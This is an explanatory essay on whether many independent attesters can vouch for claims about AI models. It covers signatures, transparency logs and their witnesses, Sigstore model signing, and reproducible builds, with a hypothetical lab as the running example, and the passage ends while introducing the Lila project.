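# Distributed vouching networks for AI: can many independent attesters replace one authority?

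## What it means to vouch for a claim about an AI system

In a distributed vouching network, many separate parties record, sign for or repeat a claim, so that people who rely on it need not trust any one of them. Web browsers and open-source software projects already use such networks, but AI companies mostly do not. When a company publishes a test score or describes its training data, outsiders take its word or that of a single certifier. Whether many attesters could do the certifier's job is partly a technical and partly a political question, and it bears on the 2026 dispute over who should test AI models.

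### Three claims about one model

Suppose a lab called Calder releases a model called Wren. Calder sells access to Wren over the internet but gives the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, only to a few outside testers. Calder makes three claims. The first is that Wren scored 12% on a test of hacking skill, which Calder presents as reassuringly low. The second is that Calder did not train Wren on a set of patient records leaked from a hospital. The third is that Wren generated a one-page summary of a patient's history that a clinic now has.

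The staff who ran the test could know whether the score is right. So could an outsider with access to the model, the test questions and the settings, who could rerun the test and see whether the result comes out near 12%. Someone who has only the published number can't tell whether it was reported honestly.

Claims about the dataset are harder to vouch for. Even the people who assembled the training data may be wrong about what it contains, since records can come in unnoticed as part of a larger collection. Repeating the training would not settle the question either. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, consider it infeasible to check a model's weights against its training recipe, even with the full recipe, because most training involves randomness.

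Calder's servers may hold a record of the exchange that produced the summary, but the clinic has only a page of text that many models could have written. The clinic might plausibly suspect Calder of substituting another model, since running a cheaper one saves money. Allen and colleagues point out that organisations fairly often claim to run one program when others suspect them of running a different one.

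Publishers usually make such claims in a model card, a document posted alongside a model that describes its uses, test results and risks. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take model cards at face value, because nothing stops a publisher from lying in one. Asking for full disclosure only partly solves this, since honest publishers also have reasons to keep training data private. It would help if readers could check a claim without the publisher disclosing everything, and cryptography provides some of the tools for this.

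### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. NIST, the US standards agency, compares it to a fingerprint and expects that, with an approved procedure, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash or find two different files with the same hash. If Calder publishes the hash of Wren's weights on release day, a tester who receives the weights three months later can compute the hash again and check whether the file is the same. But a hash can only show whether two files are identical. If someone adds one space to a copy of the leaked patient records, the copy will have a new hash, so a search of the training data for the old hash will miss it.

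A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key and the file can check it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lists two uses for signatures, detecting unauthorised changes and confirming the signer's identity. It also describes non-repudiation, which means the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence and the signer cannot easily disown it later. Non-repudiation is important for test scores. If Calder signs a statement of 12% and a tester then gets 40%, Calder cannot easily deny having published the 12% figure, though it can still argue about the settings.

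An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that some claim is true. The attester is the person, organisation or machine that makes the statement. The relying party is whoever uses attestations to decide whether to believe the claim, such as the clinic, an insurer or a regulator. Engineers often use "attester" more narrowly. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, defines an attester as a system that produces evidence about itself, which a separate verifier appraises for the relying party. In the broader sense, a university group that reruns the hacking test and signs its result is also an attester.

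### A single issuer and its failure

A signature shows which key made it, but a key is just a number, so something has to connect that number to the name Calder. On the web, certificate authorities do this. They are organisations whose signatures browsers accept as proof of who runs a website. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of authorities. When a website presents its certificate, the browser checks that an authority on the list has signed it. Before signing, the authority should have checked that the applicant controls the address.

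This works very well for the user. One quick check covers millions of sites, including ones the user has never heard of, and the user doesn't have to judge any of them. A single certifier for AI claims would have the same appeal. It would examine Wren once and sign the result, and no clinic or insurer would have to work out how to test a model.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority founded by notaries in 1998, shows how vouching can fail. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an investigation published by the Dutch government, reconstructs the break-in. An intruder got into the company's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 and by 1 July had reached the part of the network that held the certificate-signing machines. The intruder first tried to create rogue certificates the next day and first succeeded on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after someone repaired a broken routine check and it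 found certificates that were missing from the office records. Staff revoked the ones they could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem.

They had missed a certificate for Google's domains. For weeks in August an attacker used it to pose as Google and intercept users' traffic. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and treated the figure as a rough estimate of the number of people affected. The attack came to light on 28 August because a Gmail user posted a browser warning on a Google support forum. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted it did the same. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

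The details of the DigiNotar breach matter more for AI than its outline does. DigiNotar's own key had signed the rogue Google certificate, so the certificate would have passed an ordinary signature check. It was caught because the user's browser, Chrome, ran an extra check on Google's certificates. DigiNotar's logs were little help because they were stored on its eight signing servers, all of which the intruder had compromised. Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so a log that looked normal was no evidence that nothing had happened. Investigators listed 531 rogue certificates but could not say that the list was complete. The intruder might also have made certificates that looked identical to legitimate ones, so nobody could separate the good from the bad, and honest customers lost their certificates too.

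The weakness persisted after DigiNotar. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare between February 2024 and August 2025, without permission. Fina attributed them to internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Fina also said it had destroyed the private keys, which Cloudflare could not verify. Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities included Fina, but the lists from Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not, so exposure depended on which list a device used. One careless authority on a list is enough to put every site at risk for devices that use it, because any authority on the list can sign for any address.

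### Letting hardware or mathematics do the vouching

Hardware might be able to vouch for some of Calder's claims without involving an organisation. A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs code in isolation, even from the computer's own operating system, and signs a statement of what it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that such hardware might show that a particular safety test gave a particular result, or that a developer left a prohibited dataset out of training, which are almost exactly two of Calder's three claims.

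Speed is no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it. It made answering users' requests about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, and training on eight chips 10–13% slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had named the lack of support for work across several chips as the main obstacle. These results show that such support now exists within one machine, but the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

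The more serious difficulty is that the clinic has to trust the chip maker. The hardware's signature carries weight because a chain of certificates links it to the manufacturer, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the relying party's trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure. Relying on a chip maker instead of Calder is probably an improvement, since a chip maker has less at stake in Wren's score, but the clinic still depends on a single issuer, which was the weakness with DigiNotar. There is a second problem when Wren runs in Calder's own data centre, because Calder, whose word is in doubt, would have physical access to the machines. Allen and colleagues explain that designers built these hardware environments to withstand hostile software and, in the server versions, gave up resistance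 to physical attack in return for speed.

A zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't depend on a manufacturer, is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it reveals none of the secret inputs. Calder could use one to prove that a fixed set of weights produced the summary from the clinic's notes, and the clinic could check the proof without seeing the weights. However, these proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing proof system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. For one run of the model, producing the proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds.

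### Authentic and true

People may take a signature on a claim to show who made the statement, that the file is unaltered, that a computation was done as described, or that the content is true.

If the signature on the summary matches Calder's public key, Calder made the statement, provided it has kept its private key safe and whoever certified the key did so properly. The same check shows that nobody has changed the file since Calder signed it. Neither fact proves that Wren wrote the summary. Calder could have signed text written by a cheaper model or by an employee.

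Showing that the computation went as described requires further evidence, such as an attestation from a trusted execution environment or a zero-knowledge proof. Allen and colleagues express the claim to be proved as Output = Program(Input), and illustrate it with a user who asks a chatbot about a shadow of the wrong colour. The user receives a diagnosis of a fatal disease and a demand for payment in cryptocurrency within hours. A certificate for the computation would help the user work out whether the named model gave that answer to that question or someone had substituted it. The certificate would still be valid if the model had made the disease up.

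So an authentic output can still be false. Suppose the patient's notes record a penicillin allergy and Wren leaves it out of the summary. Calder's signature is valid, the file is intact, and the proof passes verification, but a doctor who relies on the summary may harm the patient. The cryptography links the text to a key and a computation, but no step checks whether the text is right about the patient.

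C2PA, a coalition that maintains a standard for attaching signed histories to images, video and documents, acknowledges in its explainer that such a history cannot by itself show whether the content is accurate. In *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, the web's standard for digital credentials, Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025) likewise write that verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true, and that whoever receives one must still apply their own rules before relying on it. Allen and colleagues describe how someone could make a correctly signed photograph of something that never happened, without any hacking, by displaying an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographing the screen with a camera that follows the C2PA standard.

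Calder's other claims have the same gap. The 12% may be the correct result of the run Calder describes and still mislead, if Calder gave Wren ten minutes on problems that a real attacker would spend a week on. Calder could record a list of its training data in a ledger that nobody can alter, but if the list left out the patient records when Calder entered it, the ledger would preserve the omission.

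To find out whether the content of a claim is true, somebody has to examine the thing itself, as when another clinician reads the notes or another lab runs the test. The argument for using many parties starts from this need, but existing networks use them in quite different ways. Since the DigiNotar affair, Certificate Transparency has had many parties record web certificates in public, so that an issuer cannot easily sign one in secret. Users of the encryption program PGP vouch for people by signing the keys of those they know. Rebuilders repeat the work by compiling a program from its source code and publishing whether they got the same file.

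## Public logs and the witnesses that check them

Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency in 2011, after the DigiNotar break-in. The system puts certificates into public logs, so that a website's owners can find any certificate for it that they did not request. It doesn't stop a certificate authority from signing a certificate it should not sign. In *CTng*, Kong, James and colleagues (2026) count six organisations that run such logs and 13 that run monitors, which are services that search the logs for suspicious certificates.

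### From the application to the browser

Suppose the clinic applies to a certificate authority for a website certificate. The authority checks that the clinic controls the site's address, then makes a precertificate, which has the contents of the future certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks the precertificate's format and returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log operator's signed promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate and gives the certificate to the clinic.

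When a patient opens the site, the browser checks the authority's signature and then the timestamps. Firefox requires two timestamps from different log operators for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three for a certificate valid for longer. It counts only timestamps from logs on a list that Google maintains. Chrome and Safari also reject certificates without timestamps, so most authorities take part in logging.

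The browser normally does not look in the log for the entry, because asking a log about every certificate would reveal which sites a person visits. Kong and colleagues report that Safari avoids such checks, while Chrome makes them for a small share of certificates, in a way that partly hides the site. So the browser relies on the operator's promise, and monitors have to find out whether the operator kept it. They regularly download the new entries, check that the old ones are still in place, and alert a website's owner when an unexpected certificate for it appears.

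### Checking a log with a few hashes

A log can hold hundreds of millions of certificates, too many to download just to check one. Logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes as a binary tree in which every node contains a hash of the two nodes below it. The certificates are at the bottom, and the log operator signs the hash at the top, called the root.

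Take a log with eight certificates. The log hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h1 and h2 together give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. Hashing h12 with h34 gives h1234, the other half of the tree gives h5678, and these two give the root. Now suppose someone has certificate 3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the certificate is in the log. The log supplies three hashes, and the checker computes the rest:

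| Hash from the log | What the checker computes |
|---|---|
| none | h3, from the certificate itself |
| h4 | h34, from h3 and h4 |
| h12 | h1234, from h12 and h34 |
| h5678 | the root, from h1234 and h5678 |

If the result equals the signed root, certificate 3 is in the tree. These three hashes are an inclusion proof. A log operator could forge a proof for a certificate that isn't in the tree only by finding two different inputs with the same hash.

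Three hashes are enough because eight is two to the third power, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, has closed a log section containing 144,660,325 entries. That number is between two to the 27th power and two to the 28th, so a proof needs at most 28 hashes, which at 32 bytes each take up less than a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Say a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries and returns when it has eight. The old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The new root is the hash of h1234 and h5678, where h5678 is the hash of h56 and h78. The log sends h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor recomputes the old root from h1234 and h56 and compares it with the one it saved. It then computes the new root from all three hashes. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 between the two visits, h1234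 would have changed, and the monitor could not get both roots from the same three hashes.

### Split views

Both kinds of proof concern a single tree, but a dishonest operator can keep two and show them to different people. This attack is called a split view. For example, an attacker who wants to impersonate the clinic might control both a certificate authority and a log. The attacker shows a tree containing the rogue certificate to anybody who checks on behalf of the patients, and a tree without it to the clinic's monitor. Each tree grows properly and passes every consistency check, so neither side notices the attack.

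The two sides could catch the operator by comparing the roots they received, because two conflicting roots signed by the same operator prove cheating. Researchers have proposed "gossip" protocols for this, but according to Kong and colleagues nobody has standardised or deployed them for Certificate Transparency. The web instead relies on the rule of two or three timestamps, so that an attacker has to corrupt more than one log. This protects users less than it seems to, because the certificate authority, which may be the dishonest party, chooses which of the approved logs to use. Corrupt logs could also sign timestamps and never add the entry, with no need for a second tree.

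Other transparency logs use witnesses, which sign a log's current root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root they signed. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to establish that a log only grows, but detecting a split view takes several. Because witnesses don't look at what the entries contain, witnessing takes little work and the same witness can serve almost any log. Somebody else still has to read the entries, since a witness to a firmware log, for example, can't tell whether the firmware is genuine.

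Niels argued on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs for software signatures, that a single witness signature gives no evidence about the log's past, because it might be the first that the witness ever made. But two signatures from the same witness show that everything in the smaller tree is still in the larger one.

Niels also pointed out that the user's software and the monitor need to share some witnesses. If they trust separate sets, the log's operator can show each set a different tree and nobody will notice. As one remedy, Niels suggested making the operator commit to a root before learning which witness is asking, so that the operator can't easily split the witnesses into two groups.

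### How many witnesses must sign

Requiring a minimum number of signatures can guarantee overlap between witnesses. Suppose there are n witnesses, of whom at most f are dishonest, and users' software accepts a root only if k of them have signed it. To keep up a split view, the operator needs k signatures on each of two conflicting trees. That takes 2k signatures in total, and there are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both trees.

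An honest witness will not sign both trees, because the second would fail the consistency check against the first. The split view is therefore impossible if the overlap is too large for the dishonest witnesses to fill alone:

2k − n > f

It would be easy to satisfy this by demanding a signature from everyone, but then a single dishonest witness could block the log by refusing to sign. The honest ones have to be able to reach the threshold without help:

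n − f ≥ k

Since k can be at most n − f, the first condition requires 2(n − f) − n > f. This simplifies to n > 3f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

With 15 witnesses and up to four dishonest ones, a threshold of k = 10 works. Any two groups of ten share at least five members, so at least one of those is honest, and the eleven honest witnesses can supply ten signatures even if one of them is offline. A simple majority of eight would be much weaker, because two groups of eight may share only one witness, and if that one is dishonest the operator can get both trees signed. No threshold works if five of the 15 are dishonest, because tolerating five requires at least 16 witnesses.

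This arithmetic assumes that witnesses do not talk to each other, but they do in CTng, a design by Kong and colleagues. Its witnesses are the monitors that already read the web's certificate logs. When a monitor receives a new signed root, it forwards the root to the others and waits long enough for any conflicting root to reach it before signing. If two conflicting roots turn up, the monitors have proof against the log and circulate that instead.

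The honest monitors have already compared what they received, so a browser needs only f + 1 signatures, enough to include one from an honest monitor, and the network needs only 2f + 1 members. A network of 15 monitors could then tolerate seven dishonest members instead of four. The prototype ran with 32 monitors and a limit of eight dishonest ones, and it handled certificates faster than certificate authorities worldwide currently issue them.

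CTng gets its better ratio by making assumptions about timing. The monitors' clocks must roughly agree, and messages between honest monitors must arrive within a known time. An attacker who could delay those messages beyond that limit might get two honest monitors to sign different roots. In the worst case, a new certificate must wait slightly more than two update periods before every browser will accept it, or about two days if updates are daily. A network that can tolerate eight dishonest monitors needs at least 17 monitors in total, but only 13 organisations run monitors now.

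### Counting operators

The figure of 15 witnesses comes from the ArmoredWitness project, which uses small devices with open-source hardware and software that only witness logs. A transparency.dev post reports that trusted custodians hold 15 of these devices. With k = 10, such a network should withstand four dishonest members if the members fail independently. But the same post describes TrustFabric, the Google team that operates the network, as the single "reputational unit" behind it.

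Fifteen custodians offer some protection, for instance against theft or against pressure on one of them. They offer little against a mistake in the software that all the devices run or a decision by the team that runs the network, because for those risks n is 1 and f has to be 0.

There are more operators now, though not many. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, describes the Sigsum project's first published list of logs and witnesses for production use. Its three witnesses belong to Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, which all have the same parent company. Rudberg acknowledges this as a weakness. transparency.dev lists further witnesses that Google's team runs on ordinary servers for development and staging, with a production witness still in preparation. IPng Networks, a small independent company, offers testing and staging witnesses, described in its *Certificate Transparency*.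 Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging system, and its operator warns that it has a fair chance of running into bugs.

That makes six organisations, but only four independent groups if the three sister companies count as one. Four is the smallest number that can tolerate any dishonesty, since f = 1 requires n to be at least 4, with k = 3. A network that could survive one bad operator is therefore barely achievable, and only if all four groups run witnesses that others can depend on. For now, several of these witnesses are explicitly not meant to be depended on.

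Software can also mistakenly count signatures instead of the parties behind them. Sigstore, a project that logs signatures on open-source software, provides a library that developers can set to require confirmation from more than one log. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a security notice, reports that the library counted confirmations without checking that they came from different logs, so one compromised log could meet a threshold of two or more by itself. Sigstore fixed the error in version 1.2.0.

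### Cheaper logs

The number of log operators depends partly on cost. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, when the original standard for the logs came out. Aas puts the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures. Each six-month section of a log took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and a test log failed when it hit the database's size limit.

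Monitors often overloaded a log when they tried to read all of it, so operators limited how fast anyone could download, which slowed the search for bad certificates. Several important logs also failed to add entries within the permitted delay, and browsers can stop trusting a log for that.

A newer design, the static log, replaces the database with ordinary files. Each file holds 256 certificates or hashes and never changes once it is full, so operators can keep the files in cheap storage and serve copies from anywhere. A static log also adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the timestamp, which removes the delay. These changes help against overload and accidents, but a dishonest operator can still sign a timestamp for a certificate that isn't in the log.

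The first static log costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025). In September 2025, five organisations (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo) still logged most of the world's certificates, but IPng Networks had just become what Ristić calls the first smaller independent operator. Let's Encrypt has since switched completely to static logs and, according to Encryption Consulting, shut down its old logs on 28 February 2026.

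From March 2029, certificates can be valid for at most 47 days, which Ristić expects will at least double the number that logs must record. Ristić also worries that the logs have become a bottleneck, because an authority that can't get enough timestamps can't issue certificates. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) proposes building public logging into the certificate itself, which would reduce the overhead.

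### The 1.1.1.1 certificates

Cheaper logs make it easier to read every entry, but someone still has to read them. The twelve certificates that the Croatian authority Fina issued without permission were for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up other internet addresses. An attacker who had one of these certificates, its private key and a way to intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina.

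All twelve certificates were in the public logs, and they looked unusual. They named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and listed domain names such as test1.hr alongside 1.1.1.1. Nobody had registered most of those domains. Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It issued the last on 26 August 2025. By then it had revoked nine of them on its own, some within minutes and one after six weeks.

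The other three were still valid when someone posted about the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first. Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for security researchers over the next two days, but its staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September reached the right team, which replied within 34 minutes. Fina revoked the three the next morning.

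Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to certificates they did not request. It lists three failures of its own. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses like 1.1.1.1. Even if it had, Cloudflare had no adequate filter for the alerts about its own names, and there were too many for staff to review by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, the company had not switched them on for all its domains.

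The discovery also took some luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the software that connects to address look-up services does not, so Fina's certificates would have worked with that software even if they had never been logged. In its explanation, Fina mentioned their publication as a consequence of its error. Cloudflare objected that the error was signing certificates for an address Fina did not control, not publishing them.

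A public log makes false statements discoverable, but someone still has to check it. Paying a monitor to do this is only a partial solution. *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, by Sun, Lin and colleagues, cites findings that five popular monitoring services do not always return every certificate for a domain, and Certificate Transparency has no mechanism for holding a careless or dishonest monitor to account.

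### Signing model files

Sigstore applies the same approach to software, and since 2025 to AI models. Suppose Calder wants the outside testers who receive Wren's weights to be able to check them. A program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. A Calder employee then logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft one, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the account to a new key. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest with the key, sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and gets back an inclusion proof. Calder sends the testers the manifest, signature, certificate and proof along with the model. It never needs the key again, so it has no long-lived secret to protect.

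Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the procedure on a small IBM model, Granite 3.2. The signed model passed verification, but failed after one configuration file was deleted. The time required is modest even for big models. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to hash and sign Llama-3.1-405B, whose files total more than two terabytes. Reading and hashing the files took nearly all of that time, while signing and logging took about 0.6 seconds.

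A valid logged signature proves that someone with access to a particular account signed exactly these files. It also lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, as long as the log isn't presenting a split view. If the testers all checked against the same log entry, Calder couldn't quietly give one of them a tamer version of Wren than the others got. The signature also protects users if a model hub, or an intruder in one, swaps the files after publication.

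But the user has to know which account to expect. Attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, under names that resemble those of well-known organisations, and an impostor like this could still sign its files. Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge that a signature doesn't show what the model does or how its publisher made it. They propose a separate method for committing to the training data. Signing also doesn't help the clinic, which sends its notes to Calder's servers and never receives a model file to check.

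Someone also has to read the log. If a thief takes over Calder's account and signs a doctored model, the signature will be valid. Calder could spot the entry if it were watching the log, because it knows what it signed, just as a website's owner knows which certificates it requested. The tools for monitoring logs this way are recent. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) reports that the company was still getting Sigstore's monitoring program ready for production use in December 2025.

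Certificate Transparency works as well as it does partly because the victim of a false certificate can recognise it on sight. Most false claims about a model would have no such reader. If Calder itself publishes something false about Wren, nobody is in that position. A log would stop Calder from telling different customers different things, if they all check it, but an outsider reading the entry "12%" has no private knowledge to compare it with.

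So far, few publishers sign their models. Hugging Face already let them sign uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found signatures on fewer than 2% of models. PyPI, the main repository for Python software, also made signatures optional. Few developers used them, many signatures could not be verified, and the maintainers eventually dropped the feature. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, instead required publishers to sign.

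Sigstore removes the need to manage signing keys, and Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that model hubs could sign models by default at upload. That would probably lead to many more signed models. But web certificates reached near-complete logging because browsers rejected those without log timestamps. For model signing to become as widespread, model hubs or the software that loads models would have to reject unsigned files.

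## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilders

A signature in a public log shows which file a publisher released, but not how the publisher made it. Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. Most people install binaries that somebody else compiled, and they can't tell by looking whether a binary came from the published source. With a reproducible build, anyone who repeats the compilation gets an identical file, so rebuilders can check a published binary against their own.

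### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, first changed a C compiler to recognise the source of login, the program that checks passwords. When the compiler compiled login, it added code that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. The source of login did not change, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change there.

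The C compiler is also written in C, and developers compile each new version with the previous one. So Thompson added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. Once he had compiled this version and installed the binary, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with that binary still got a compiler with the backdoor. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried the attack on an experimental victim, who never noticed it.

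Rebuilders are exposed to the same attack. If ten of them use the same infected compiler, they will all produce the same infected file and agree that it is correct.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answers Thompson with a second compiler. Suppose A is the binary of a suspect compiler, s is its published source, and compiling s with A gives A again. The tester compiles s with T, an unrelated compiler for the same language, and gets a new compiler, X. X will differ from A because T generates machine code differently, but X should behave as s specifies.

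The tester then uses X to compile s again, producing Y. If A is a faithful build of s, A and X both follow s, so they should translate any program identically. Compiling s with A gives A, so Y should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, Y will lack it and the files will differ.

A match shows that A corresponds to its source if certain assumptions hold, most importantly that T doesn't contain a matching backdoor. T can be slow or have other faults, as long as they don't affect how it compiles s. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, a Lisp compiler and GCC, a widely used free compiler. An attacker has to subvert two unrelated compilers in compatible ways to evade the test, without knowing which second compiler a tester will pick.

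Another approach avoids starting from a large compiler. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how developers start from a tiny binary, use it to build a simple assembler, and work up in stages to a modern compiler. The Guix project's starting binary is 357 bytes.

### Why two honest builds differ

Comparing files is only useful if honest builds produce identical files, and by default they often don't. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026), a long-time developer of reproducible builds, lists timestamps six times among the common causes of mismatches, followed by build paths and "all the rest".

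Many tools write the current date into the files they make, so a package compiled on Tuesday differs from the same package compiled on Monday. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, traced about 15% of reproducibility failures in one large software collection to such dates. The usual remedy is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives every tool the same fixed date to use instead of the current time.

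Compilers may also record the folder they ran in, which differs if one person works in /home/anna and another in /build. Builders can all use the same folder, or tell the compiler to replace the start of each path with fixed text. Two computers may list the files in the same folder in different orders, and an archive made from the list keeps that order. Sorting the file names first solves this.

Some causes of mismatched builds are more obscure. Developers traced a mismatch in the Debian package condor to the build copying the operating system's kernel version into its output. To find such problems, they use disorderfs, which shuffles file order, and diffoscope, which shows where two files differ. If they can't fix the build, a program can remove the variation afterwards, though Debian considers this a temporary workaround.

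### From source code to a published verdict

Debian, a free operating system maintained largely by volunteers, has the most developed system for rebuilding. For version 5.8.1-2 of its package of xz, a file compression program, Debian's archive holds the source from the xz developers, the packaging files that Debian adds, and a short control file with the hashes of both. A Debian maintainer signed the control file in October 2025.

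When a package like this arrives, a Debian build machine compiles it and writes a .buildinfo file, which records the build environment, including the versions of the other packages it used. The rebuilder at reproduce.debian.net uses this file to recreate the environment as a minimal system with the recorded versions. It then compiles the source and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. The rebuilder's clock, processor, memory and kernel may differ from those of the original machine. The Debian Release Team's *Reproducible builds* lists these as expected differences, so a package has to come out the same despite them.

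The software that does this, rebuilderd, marks a package GOOD if the files match. It marks the package BAD in all other cases, as its developer explained in *rebuilderd release and DiVOC Arch Linux Rebuilding workshop*. A BAD result therefore doesn't by itself indicate tampering, since the cause could be a stray date or a failed build.

Debian had run a different test since 2015 that compiles each package twice under deliberately varied conditions. That test works well for finding causes of variation, but both builds happen on the testers' own machines. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind both services, points out that only trying to reproduce the distributed files can reveal whether someone has compromised the official build machines.

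### Debian's rule and the packages that fail

*Bits from the release team* (Debian Release Team, May 2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Since 2017, Debian's policy had been only that packages should be reproducible.

The enforced rule is narrower than the announcement suggests. New versions first enter a collection called unstable and then move to testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. The software that controls the move to testing now blocks new packages that reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce, and existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay. Levsen says that maintainers can ask for exceptions and that Debian will be fairly liberal about them for its next release, codenamed forky. Levsen suggests zero unreproducible packages in the main collection as a possible goal for the release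 after that.

Even so, few other software collections come close to Debian's rates:

| What people tried to rebuild | Share that came out identical |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PCs | 97.2% |
| Debian's current stable release, for ordinary PCs | 95.6% |
| Security updates to that stable release | 82.7% |
| Popular Python packages, with the better of two tools | 19.1% |
| Docker images, of those that could be built at all | 2.7% |

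Levsen gave the Debian figures in May 2026. The low rate for security updates comes from only 15 failing source packages, but users need to install these updates quickly. The Python figure comes from Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, who studied 12,180 popular releases. Reproducible Builds summarised their study in July 2026. Much AI software is written in Python, so the low rate affects AI developers directly. Solarin studied Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Reproducible Builds reported that adjusting the build set-up helped, but 78.7% of the buildable images were still unreproducible.

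### Who rebuilds, and who listens

Levsen counted five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and appealed for more by asking the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" The Debian Wiki's public list, *puclic/known rebuilderd instances*, has six rows, one of them empty, and gives addresses for only four instances. The four are reproduce.debian.net itself, two run by the companies Visar Systems and Evolix, and one run by someone who goes by cen.

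Rebuilders' published results protect a user only if the user's computer checks them before installing software. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) introduced a tool that adds this check to Debian's package installer. The user picks n rebuilders to trust and sets a threshold k. Before a package is installed, the tool requests signed statements from the rebuilders and refuses the package unless at least k of them confirm it. Choosing k raises the same questions here as it does for witnesses.

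The tool is experimental, though Debian now includes it in testing. A strict policy would also be inconvenient. Levsen's slides show a computer with 2,268 packages, of which 60 are not reproducible and so could never reach the threshold. The user can put such packages on a list to "blindly trust". kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example of a candidate for this list. The kernel controls the entire computer, so exempting it could matter more than all the other packages combined.

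Counting confirmations is also hard. In *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released*, kpcyrd (2026) describes a related tool that reports how much of a system is reproducible. kpcyrd considered having it show how many parties had reproduced each package, but hesitated because a user might query three web addresses that belong to only two operators, and matching domain names would not reliably reveal this. Sigstore's library had the same problem with logs.

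### Collecting reports from ordinary users

Rebuilding everything on dedicated machines limits how many parties can take part. In *Lila*, Malka and Engelen (2026) propose collecting results from builds that people are running anyway. Lila works with Nix, a software installation system with more than 80,000 packages. Each package has a precise build recipe with its own hash, so two people can easily tell whether they built the same thing.

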